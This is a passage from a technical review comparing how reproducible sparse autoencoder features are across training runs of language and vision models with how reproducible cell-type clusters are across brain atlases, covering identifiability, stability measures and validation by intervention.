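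$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ is the set of five sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The early features have to be general because the smallest dictionary cannot rely on later ones. Later features can specialise, but if an early feature stopped responding to "Lily", the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions would get worse.

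On Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption from 0.49 for BatchTopK to 0.05, measured on features for a word's first letter with about 40 active features per token. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70 per cent of variance explained instead of 72), and training took about 50 per cent longer. The approach is already widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have nested dictionaries and cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

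Nested dictionaries still don't form a taxonomy. Every cell cluster belongs to one subclass, but feature 3,000 in a Matryoshka SAE has no assigned parent among the first 2,048 features. Researchers can look for a likely parent by checking which general features are active on the same tokens, but there may be several or none. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will recur in another training run.

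Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing replicability level by level in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with their own Ordered SAE, which treats every position in the dictionary as a separate nesting level. They trained nine 4,096-feature SAEs of each type on Gemma 2 2B and calculated the average matched cosine for the first 128 features, the first 256 and so on.

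The early features of the Ordered SAEs agreed well across seeds, but agreement fell sharply among later features. Somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 features, agreement dropped below that of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen levels. Over the whole dictionary, the Ordered SAEs were less stable than either Matryoshka version.

Too little training of the late features may explain this decline, even though it resembles the one from subclasses to clusters. When Wang and colleagues trained two Ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M from the same starting weights on different text, the average cosine similarity over the whole dictionary was about 0.8. They suspect that the later features had hardly moved from their starting points. If so, two runs with different seeds would disagree on those features regardless of how specific they were.

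The Matryoshka SAEs with fixed levels provide a little evidence that the levels recur across runs. Wang and colleagues matched the features from two runs and correlated their positions in the two lists. The correlation was near zero within the first level of 128 features, as expected, because training doesn't fix the order inside a level. It rose to around 0.5 once they included later levels, so a feature general enough to appear early in one run tended to appear early in the other.

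Wang and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma, which is closer to what neuroscientists mean by replicability. With different seeds, stability was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower across collections than within one, and the pattern from early to late features was similar.

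## Why independent runs disagree

Two runs may disagree because they had too little data, because training stopped at different imperfect solutions, because the dictionary was too small to hold every feature, or because the same activations can be divided in several equally good ways. More than one of these causes can apply, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### A theorem about when runs agree

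An SAE is identifiable if the data and the training objective single out one dictionary, apart from the order of its features. Ghosh and colleagues proved that runs converge on the same features if identifiability and three other conditions hold:

1. **Common objective.** Both runs use the same SAE design, loss and preprocessing, and draw on the same population of activations.
2. **Statistical consistency.** As the sample grows, the average loss on it approaches the average loss over the whole population, for every possible setting of the weights at once.
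3. **Optimisation consistency.** As the sample grows, training gets ever closer to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
4. **Identifiability.** Every SAE with the lowest population loss has the same features, and any clearly different set of features has a loss that is higher by a definite margin.

The theorem compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. The distance between their decoders is

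$$d_D = \min_{P} \lVert D_{q} - D_{1} P \rVert_F$$

where the columns of $D_q$ and $D_1$ are the two sets of decoder directions, all of length 1, and $P$ puts the second set in a different order. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the distance is zero only if the two SAEs have identical directions. The distance between the encoders, $d_E$, has the same form. Under the four conditions, both distances shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, for any fixed $q$ above zero.

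In the proof, the first two conditions give both runs the same target, the third brings each run close to it, and the fourth ensures that there is only one dictionary to find. The same reasoning covers two runs with different seeds, since each would end up near the same dictionary. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how much data is enough.

| Explanation | Condition that fails | What we should see if it is right |
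|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Statistical consistency | Disagreement fades as the data grow |
| Training stuck in different local optima | Optimisation consistency | Better training lowers the loss and raises agreement |
| Too little room in the dictionary | Identifiability, if different subsets of features give the same loss | A larger dictionary raises agreement |
| Several equally good divisions | Identifiability | Individual features differ, but together they cover the same directions |

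Two brain atlases don't meet the first condition if one laboratory measures whole cells and the other measures nuclei. The SAE seed experiments meet it by design, so any disagreement between their runs must be due to the other three conditions.

### Too little data

In most seed experiments, both SAEs are trained on the same activations in the same order, so differences between samples cannot cause the disagreement. Scarce data can still contribute indirectly, because a small sample may leave many dictionaries with almost the same loss, and the starting weights then determine which one each run learns.

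Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how feature stability across seeds changed during training. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs and unstable if it had none in either, and excluded the rest. With 64 active features per token, 15 per cent of the classified features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. More tokens also meant more training steps, so the rise may be due to either.

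In the seed experiments on GPT-2, the improvement levelled off with about 8 per cent of features still unstable, even with 10 billion tokens. Lack of data is therefore a good explanation for disagreement between lightly trained SAEs, but not for the disagreement that remains after long training.

### Training that misses the best solution

Different starting weights can lead training to different local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. This is hard to demonstrate on real activations because nobody knows the best possible solution, so the clearest evidence comes from artificial data with known features.

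Wang and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 random directions in an 80-dimensional space, with five active at a time. Random directions almost guarantee that only one dictionary can reproduce the data exactly with five active features. Ordinary SAEs did not find it. Over ten runs, their features had an average matched cosine of 0.48 with the true directions and 0.57 between runs. The researchers' Ordered SAEs, which rank features by importance, reached 0.81 with the true directions and 0.66 between runs. Their reconstruction error was less than a third as large, so ordinary training had missed a better solution.

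*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a larger failure of this kind. None of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with nested features, where one appears only together with another, recovered the full set of true features. None merged nested features either, although the lowest-loss solution is known to do so in a case with just two. The SAEs rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but they used about ten times as many active features as necessary, and the median best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 runs over a wider range of settings gave similar results.

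The encoder may be partly responsible for the disagreement. It computes all the feature strengths in a single step, and these are often not the best strengths for the current dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes that training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these poor strengths, which makes runs diverge. The paper's alternative method solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation before each dictionary update. It recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly on artificial data, and on vision and language models it produced substantially more consistent features across seeds than existing methods.

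This is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't test the effect of local optima alone, because the set of possible solutions also changes once the strengths no longer have to come from a simple encoder.

### Too little room in the dictionary

Suppose a model represents three things, two of them equally common and equally strong, and the SAE has room for only two features. Once it has learned the third thing, learning either of the other two gives the same loss. Two runs may therefore learn different features, even though both are real. If one of the two is slightly more common, there is a single best choice, but its advantage may be so small that the starting weights determine which one a run learns.

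Several earlier results fit this account. Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries lack features that larger ones contain, and Paulo and Belrose found interpretable features that appeared in only one of their runs. Unstable features also contribute little to reconstruction, as we'd expect of features competing for the last few places in a dictionary.

However, larger dictionaries usually don't agree better than smaller ones, which suggests that lack of room isn't the main cause. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the share of unstable features fell at four of the nine layers and rose at five. It fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2, as expected if the smaller dictionary lacked room, but rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

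The number of active features, $k$, also limits what an SAE can represent. Song and colleagues note that if $k$ is smaller than the number of things present in an activation, the SAE has to merge some of them or leave some out. If $k$ is too large, they suggest, the SAE has to select among near-duplicate features, and the selection may vary from run to run. With 256 active features per token, Lim and colleagues found that only 3.4 per cent of features were stable. Most of the dictionary was dead, but even among the live features the stable share was only about 16 per cent. They found hardly any near-duplicates even at this setting, so near-duplicates can't explain the instability in that experiment.

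### Several equally good divisions

Disagreement can persist with unlimited data, perfect training and plenty of room. Suppose a model represents three things along the three coordinate axes, and one SAE learns those axes as its features. Another SAE learns these directions instead:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1)$$

These directions each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other (for example, $u_1 \cdot u_2 = (-2-2+4)/9 = 0$), so they span the same three-dimensional space as the axes. The cosine between a direction and an axis is the direction's entry for that axis, which is always either −0.33 or 0.67. Under a 0.7 rule, no direction in one SAE matches any direction in the other.

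The training loss may not distinguish the two SAEs either. To reconstruct the activation (3, 3, 2), the first uses strengths of 3, 3 and 2, and the second uses 7/3, 7/3 and 10/3. Both reconstructions are exact, both SAEs have three active features, and both sets of strengths add up to 8, so the L1 penalty is the same. This is true of every activation that has no negative entries and no entry larger than two-thirds of the total. If all the data meet these conditions, the two SAEs have the same training loss.

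Sparsity removes this freedom when the data favour one basis. Suppose each activation contains only one of the three things, for example (3, 0, 0). The first SAE needs one active feature. The second would need strengths of −1, 2 and 2, which is impossible because strengths are never negative. If only one feature may be active, the second SAE does best with $u_2$ or $u_3$ at strength 2, which leaves five-ninths of the squared length unexplained. Training would clearly favour the axes.

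A general version of this condition uses the spark of a dictionary, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of features:

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z \rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\}$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. Suppose every activation combines at most $m$ features. If an activation could be written as two different combinations, their difference would be a combination of at most $2m$ features that adds up to zero. A spark above $2m$ makes that impossible. With enough varied data, the dictionary is then also unique, apart from the order and scale of its features.

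Random directions easily meet the condition. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a large random dictionary almost certainly has a spark of 769, so uniqueness would hold for up to 384 active features. But if three features lie in the same plane, they are linearly dependent and the spark is at most 3. Uniqueness is then no longer guaranteed if two features can be active together.

Another obstacle, described in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that an SAE needs two opposite features to represent something that can vary in both directions, because feature activations are never negative. Opposite directions are linearly dependent, so the spark drops to 2 and the standard theory no longer guarantees a unique dictionary. Several dictionaries might then fit equally well, but the missing guarantee doesn't prove that they do.

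### Reproducible subspaces in GPT-2

If runs merely divide the same region of activation space differently, their unstable features should still cover the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions a group of features fills, using the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The values $p_k$ are the singular values of the group's decoder directions, rescaled to add up to 1. They measure how strongly the group uses each dimension. A group that uses four dimensions equally has an effective rank of 4, and unequal use lowers the effective rank. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and 81 per cent for stable ones.

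The researchers then found that the main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for the unstable features in another nearly as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE also worked almost as well on another. The unstable features therefore occupy similar regions in every run, even though their individual directions rarely recur.

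However, 65 per cent of 768 dimensions is about 500, which is most of the space. This is much weaker evidence than finding the same small plane in every run would be. Two SAEs could share a 500-dimensional subspace and have very little else in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions to check that shared subspaces could produce this kind of instability. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the general features in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, although different runs learned subspaces for them that were more alike than expected by chance. We would expect this from the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

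The 25 per cent figure is surprisingly low if the SAEs were free to choose any directions within a plane. If 20 features were scattered at random around a plane, any given direction would have a neighbour within 46 degrees, and so pass the 0.7 rule, more than 99 per cent of the time. The SAEs must have learned only a few features in the plane, or features that point partly out of it. Imperfect training therefore probably also causes some of the instability in this model.

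Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce unstable features, but they don't claim that it explains all of them.

### Days, years and colours

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. The activations for each concept lie along a curved surface, or manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

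An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. A small, fixed group of features can span all of it, with every feature active at every point, or each feature can cover one patch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs used many more features than the manifold had dimensions, and the features overlapped a good deal. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

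Features that tile a continuous shape have no natural borders between them. Suppose a concept forms a circle and an SAE covers it with three features 120 degrees apart. The SAE can reconstruct any point on the circle by mixing two neighbouring features. A second run could rotate all three features by 60 degrees and reconstruct the circle equally well, but the best match between runs for each feature would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that instability across seeds can arise this way, with each run finding a different but equally valid description of the same shape.

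Matching by decoder cosine detects this poorly because features that belong to the same manifold may point in quite different directions. In a test with colours, days and temperatures, decoder cosines did not group the features correctly, and statistics on which features are active together did much better. A fair comparison between runs would therefore first group the features within each SAE and then check whether the groups match.

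### Gradients between cell types

Cell clusters can have the same problem, because any border along a smooth gradient of gene activity is partly arbitrary. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic, Yao and colleagues sorted 23,822 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex into 133 clusters, then repeatedly reclassified each cell to see whether it stayed in its cluster. Most cells did, and the researchers called these core cells. They called cells that moved between two or more clusters intermediate cells. Some pairs of neighbouring clusters had many intermediate cells between them, while others had few or none. Where there are many, a small change in the data or method can easily shift the border.

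A gradient in gene activity could be a quirk of RNA measurements, so it helps to check other properties of the cells. Patch-seq records a neuron's electrical behaviour, traces its shape and sequences its RNA. Scala, Kobak and colleagues used it on more than 1,300 neurons in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (2021). Broad families of neurons differed clearly in shape and electrical behaviour, but neighbouring clusters within a family were similar and often had no clear boundary between them.

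This is consistent with broad groups replicating better than fine clusters. It also means more cells or better software would not necessarily make two laboratories agree on the fine clusters, because the differences among the cells may not make one border better than another. But some fine divisions, such as the one that separates chandelier cells from other types, are not arbitrary.

### Crowded features are more stable

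Lim and colleagues found that directions in the most crowded parts of a dictionary were more stable across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, as we might if instability came from runs settling on different directions within the same regions. An isolated direction would then have no close alternatives, so every run should find it.

A feature's crowding is the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. With 64 active features per token, features in crowded regions were more likely to be stable. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active. Combining crowding with five other measurements from a single run raised the AUROC to 0.87. On GPT-2, crowding was again the best single predictor, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.70.

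One objection is that in a crowded region, any feature may have a neighbour above 0.7 in another run. If the circle had 12 evenly spaced features instead of three, each would be within 15 degrees of a feature in the other run however far the set was turned, so every feature would count as stable.

In the first of two checks, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's entire dictionary, which kept its crowded and sparse regions but destroyed any real correspondence. Because no feature then had a match above 0.7, they labelled the features with the highest cosines as stable, keeping the number of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.50), so density alone does not produce the effect.

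The second, more direct check compared the activations of each stable feature with those of its match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was higher in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Only one feature in the other run therefore responded to the same tokens. If that run had merely shifted a set of overlapping tiles, two neighbouring tiles should each have shared part of the feature's activity.

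This is strong evidence that crowded, stable features recur. It is less informative about unstable features, because the activation check covered only features that already had a match. Lim's crowded regions also differ from Gerasimov's shared subspaces, because crowding depends on a feature's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes a whole group of features. Features can lie far apart and still occupy only 500 of 768 dimensions. Both findings could therefore be true if unstable features are spread thinly over a shared subspace.

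Still, given this result, free choice within a region probably does not fully explain why runs disagree. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that many features represent in every run, while some isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. They tested only TopK SAEs, and they used the same order of training data for every seed, which probably made the runs easier to match.

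### Remedies as tests of the explanations

Methods that make SAEs more stable also provide evidence about why runs disagree. If removing one source of freedom makes runs agree, that source probably contributed to the disagreement.

**Archetypal SAEs** limit where the decoder directions can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that ordinary TopK SAEs for the vision model DINOv2 had an average matched cosine of only about 0.5 across four seeds. They therefore required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

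$$D = WA$$

Each row of $A$ is an activation, each row of $D$ is now a decoder direction, and the weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Older dictionary-learning methods are more consistent than SAEs but reconstruct less well. Fel and colleagues report stability comparable to that of the older methods, without the loss in reconstruction.

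This fits the idea that ordinary SAEs have too many acceptable solutions. But the rule itself may produce some of the agreement, because tying two runs to the same activations pulls their features together whether or not the model uses those directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried the method on text activations, so it may not carry over to language models.

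**Pooling features** from several runs leaves the objective unchanged. The pooled dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built, described earlier, nearly matched an ordinary SAE, doing slightly better on two of four standard tests (for example, 0.850 against 0.818 for how well descriptions predicted activity) and slightly worse on the other two. A stable dictionary can therefore be almost as good as one from ordinary training, which suggests that training reaches one of many solutions of similar quality. Pooling requires several full training runs, though a modest number is enough.

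The same researchers also tried changing the loss. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, so an SAE can place features there almost as it likes. They used a weighted error instead:

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

Here $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error, and raising $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to the neglected directions. Raising $\alpha$ reduced instability, as expected if the ordinary loss leaves those directions undetermined, but it also made explained variance much lower.

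Wang and colleagues proved that the best Ordered SAE is unique, including the order of its features, if the spark condition holds and features differ in how often they occur. But fixing the order cannot by itself raise the matched cosine, because matching already ignores order. The improvement on Wang's artificial data must have come from finding better solutions, as the lower reconstruction error also suggests. The improvement is therefore evidence for the local-optimum explanation.

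The benefit was not consistent, though. On a second artificial dataset, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features about equally well (around 0.9 when the features were about equally common). On Gemma 2 2B, ordering helped the early features but harmed the later ones. Training also takes more compute, and reconstruction on Gemma was slightly worse.

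**Weight regularisation**, which Jedryszek and Crook tested, penalises large weights. On handwritten digits, it raised the share of live features that passed the strict matching rule from under 2 to 22.5 per cent. But the average best cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.39, so the dictionaries did not become more alike overall. On Pythia-70M, the strict share rose sharply, even though about nine-tenths of the features died.

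Runs agreed on a higher share of features when the dictionary was a tenth of the size. This suggests that the original dictionary was too large for the available training, which left many features poorly determined. If runs disagreed mainly because the dictionary lacked room, shrinking it should have reduced agreement.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether adding a feature's direction during text generation steered the output towards the feature's described meaning. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent with regularisation. But they excluded 115 of the 300 regularised features they sampled because these had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the regularised rate to 8 per cent. They left a direct comparison with a smaller, unregularised dictionary for future work.

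## What replication shows about whether a unit is real

Researchers care about agreement between runs partly because they take it as a sign that a unit is real. For a cell cluster, "real" usually means that the brain contains a distinct kind of cell, however anyone measures it. For a feature, it usually means that the language model itself uses that direction in its calculations. The argument from replication to reality has a positive and a negative form:

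- A real unit would reappear in an independent run. This unit reappears, so it is real.
- A real unit would reappear in an independent run. This unit does not reappear, so it is not real.

The negative argument, that a unit is not real because it failed to reappear, is logically valid, so it can go wrong only if real units sometimes fail to reappear. The positive argument, that a unit is real because it reappeared, needs the extra premise that unreal units do not reappear. Without that premise, it is invalid even if real units always reappear.

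Since both premises have exceptions, it makes more sense to ask how much a replication should change our confidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{reappears})}{P(\text{not real}\mid\text{reappears})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{not real})}\times\frac{P(\text{reappears}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{reappears}\mid\text{not real})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of real units and 5 per cent of false ones reappear in a second run. If a unit reappears, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 16. But if both runs share a source of error that makes 60 per cent of false units reappear, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.3. With the original numbers, failure to reappear cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were. If the second run is so poor that it finds only 30 per cent of real units, failure to reappear cuts them only to about three-quarters.

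### Errors that repeat runs share

Laboratories that study whole cells separate them with enzymes, and this treatment can switch genes on. *Peripheral endotoxin exposure in mice activates crosstalk between phagocytes* compares mouse brain samples prepared with and without drugs that block this response. It identifies eight clusters of artificially activated immune cells, including three of microglia. A second laboratory using the same enzymes would probably find similar clusters, and MetaNeighbor could give them high replicability scores.

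*A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics* reports that many types of mouse brain cell, not only microglia, are susceptible to dissociation artifacts. *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing* examines the problem in both mouse and human tissue. The comparison between the Allen and Broad atlases offers some protection against these artifacts. Laboratories usually extract nuclei without digesting the tissue with enzymes, so a cluster that appears in both cells and nuclei is less likely to be an enzyme artifact.

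The choice of genes can also create agreement. French and colleagues matched the two atlases using variable genes. If some of these genes vary because of the same technical artifact in both laboratories, they will help to match clusters that reflect the artifact. French and colleagues also found agreement in genes they had left out of the matching, which makes this less worrying, but a technical artifact can affect those genes too.

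Two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn the same features because those activations come from the same text. If the text contains thousands of copies of one legal notice, both SAEs may learn a feature for it, even if the model does nothing special with that notice. Shared text probably doesn't explain most of the agreement on GPT-2, since most features became unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the model with an untrained copy. But it could still explain why some individual features replicate.

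SAEs may also match because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose give the example of Gemma Scope, where reportedly every SAE was trained with the same seed, which may have inflated the matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers. But neighbouring layers also carry much of the same information, so some of the matches are probably genuine. Retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed would show how many of them are.

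*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes a direct test of this effect. Besides tying their decoder directions to real activations, archetypal SAEs start from the centres of groups of similar activations, so different runs begin in much the same place. The researchers gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions, without the archetypal rule, and measured the mismatch between runs:

| SAE | Mismatch on DINOv2 | Mismatch on Pythia-160M |
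|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start alone produced better agreement than the full archetypal method, so the stability of archetypal SAEs is poor evidence that their rule leads training to the right features. This result also weakens the suggestion that they are more stable because the rule excludes alternative solutions.

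### The mouse Pax6 interneurons

The Pax6 interneurons show that a cluster can replicate well even when its place in the taxonomy is wrong. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* reports that earlier mouse atlases classified these cells under Sncg, Lamp5 and Vip.

The clusters passed the replication test. The mouse counterparts of the primate subclasses come from eight datasets and 18 brain regions. The evidence is a little weaker than this sounds, because seven of the eight datasets are from the Allen Institute and the match threshold was an AUROC of 0.60 in both directions, below the Gillis lab's usual 0.7 for this kind of score.

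The mistake was in how researchers had grouped the clusters. The Lamp5 and Vip clusters reassigned to Pax6 resemble each other more than they resemble the clusters that kept their original labels. Matching mouse clusters one by one with MetaNeighbor could not have revealed this, because a cluster wrongly labeled Lamp5 in one atlas can correctly match a cluster with the same wrong label in another, which makes the label look correct.

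Agreement on the label was also not independent evidence. Many atlases name subclasses after the same few marker genes, so the same mistake can appear in several of them. In this study, the researchers even assigned subclass labels to the Broad clusters by majority vote among the matching clusters. Replication therefore supported the claim that these cells form a group, but not that the group belongs with Lamp5 or Vip. Testing where the group belongs required a comparison with primates based on many genes.

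The primate Sncg subclass reappeared clearly when the researchers reclustered two further primate datasets, but it has no good one-to-one counterpart in mice, rats or tree shrews. They suggest that it evolved in primates from a group of Vip-like cells. If so, its failure to replicate in mice reflects a difference between species and doesn't show that the subclass isn't real.

### Real units that a second run can miss

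A study can also miss a real cell type because it sampled too few cells. If a type makes up one cell in 10,000, an atlas of 4 million cells will contain about 400 of them. A random sample of 10,000 cells will contain one on average, and about 37 per cent of such samples will contain none.

*A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (Callaway, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports that human and marmoset cells were more alike than either was to mouse cells, except in one rare type found in the brain's membranes and around its blood vessels. For that type, marmoset cells appeared closer to mouse cells. This was probably because the study had only 40 human cells of the type, too few for a good estimate of the human average, compared with 2,329 mouse cells and 463 marmoset cells. A researcher could have mistaken the result for a surprising change in evolution.

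SAEs can likewise miss features that are known to exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models. The SAEs had 3,200 features, one for each direction, and explained about 71 per cent of the variance, yet the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and three other types recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, so repeated runs could agree well on those and still miss most of the rest.

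In real models, the best candidates for features that other runs missed are interpretable features that appear in only one run. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for "the" and other words common in legal and formal documents. Its description scored 0.91, but the feature matched with it in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.27. Whether such features are real units that the other runs missed depends on what a good description proves.

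### Good descriptions of random networks

Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models ranged from 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature. It then used the description to predict whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

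In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks mostly overlapped. A random network normally receives the same code each time a word occurs, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for that word. In a control experiment, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Features from random networks were simpler, however, and tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. Features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but not in random networks. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Earlier work on chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

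A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a feature, especially if the feature responds to a single word. The legal feature is a somewhat better candidate because it seems to depend on the kind of document as well as the word. But its description only covers when the feature is active, not whether the model would behave differently without it.

### Testing features by intervention

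Li's removal test on vision models measures that difference directly. In the three main settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed.

Removing something from the model was not enough to produce these successes. None of the 3,200 pairs tested in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Li also shuffled the matches between ordinary SAEs, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

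A feature might fail to replicate because the second SAE splits it into several features. To test this, Li tried to reproduce the effect of each removal using a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. This rarely helped when the original match was weak, so most of these failures were not simple cases of feature splitting.

Of the 640 features tested in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. These features have better support than those that match only in direction, because several independently trained SAEs contain a feature with nearly the same effect on the model.

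An intervention that works in only one SAE is weaker evidence that a unit is real. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values or with decoder directions kept close to their random starting points. On a test of making precise changes to a language model's behaviour, these restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that training found the directions the model uses, because largely arbitrary directions can apparently produce useful changes too.

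This is consistent with Li's result because Korznikov and colleagues measured whether an SAE's features could produce a desired change, while Li measured whether two particular features had the same effect. Random directions did well on the first measure and failed completely on the second, so combining intervention with replication is more informative than either alone. Li's SAEs could still share errors, since they were all trained on the same images.

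### Shape, electrical behaviour, position and wiring

Researchers can check clusters of brain cells against properties not used in the clustering. The motor cortex census by Callaway and colleagues brings together eleven such studies. One is the Patch-seq study by Scala, Kobak and colleagues, whose neurons came from 77 clusters. Others mapped the positions of cells or traced their fibres.

| Property | Broad subclasses | Individual clusters |
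|---|---|---|
| Shape and electrical behaviour | Clearly different | Neighbours often differ gradually, and few clusters are uniform |
| Position | Excitatory subclasses mostly follow the layers of the cortex | Many occupy a narrow range of depths, often without sharp borders |
| Long-range wiring | Excitatory subclasses have different main targets | Many clusters reach several areas, and each area receives fibres from several clusters |

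Evidence other than gene expression therefore strongly supports the subclasses, but its support for individual clusters varies much more. Chandelier cells were uniform in shape and electrical behaviour, but cells in one cluster of Vip neurons varied considerably in how they fired after stimulation, even within a single layer.

Wiring can support some of a taxonomy's divisions and not others. The motor cortex atlas has four clusters of deep-layer neurons that send fibres out of the cortex. Comparison with earlier work suggested that one cluster sends fibres to the medulla, at the base of the brain, and that the other three do not. To test this, the researchers engineered two lines of mice, each with a marker gene for one of the two groups, and found labelled fibres in the medulla only in the line for the single cluster. This is good evidence for a division into two kinds, but it doesn't show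 that the other three clusters are distinct from one another.

A cluster may be real even if these properties don't match it. Callaway and colleagues point out that a neuron's connections may depend on events during development that its adult gene activity no longer reflects. The measurements may also be too coarse. In the Pax6 study, the electrical behaviour of Patch-seq neurons mostly varied along a gradient from Vip to Lamp5, with no clear Pax6 group, but the activity of just 25 genes separated Pax6 from the four most closely related subclasses.

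The new Pax6 label explained the electrical differences only slightly better than the old labels did. Pax6 cells had somewhat shorter electrical spikes than related cells, but their position in the brain did not set them apart. The researchers argue that replicability in gene expression, ideally across species, should therefore be the "first benchmark" for a cell type.

Their case is reasonable because no other method currently measures so many properties in so many cells. But the comparison favors gene expression, as they acknowledge, because researchers used it to define the subclasses. If they also attribute every mismatch with shape or wiring to poor measurements, shape and wiring can only count in favor of a cell type.

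### Three views of an inventory and what would refute them

Some researchers regard an inventory as a list of natural units to be discovered. Callaway and colleagues take this view of the major cell types, citing agreement between methods and between species. They are more cautious about fine clusters, where they think continuous variation may rule out a fully discrete list. For SAEs, Paulo and Belrose trace a similar view to the hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A complete list might let researchers check, for example, that a model will never lie.

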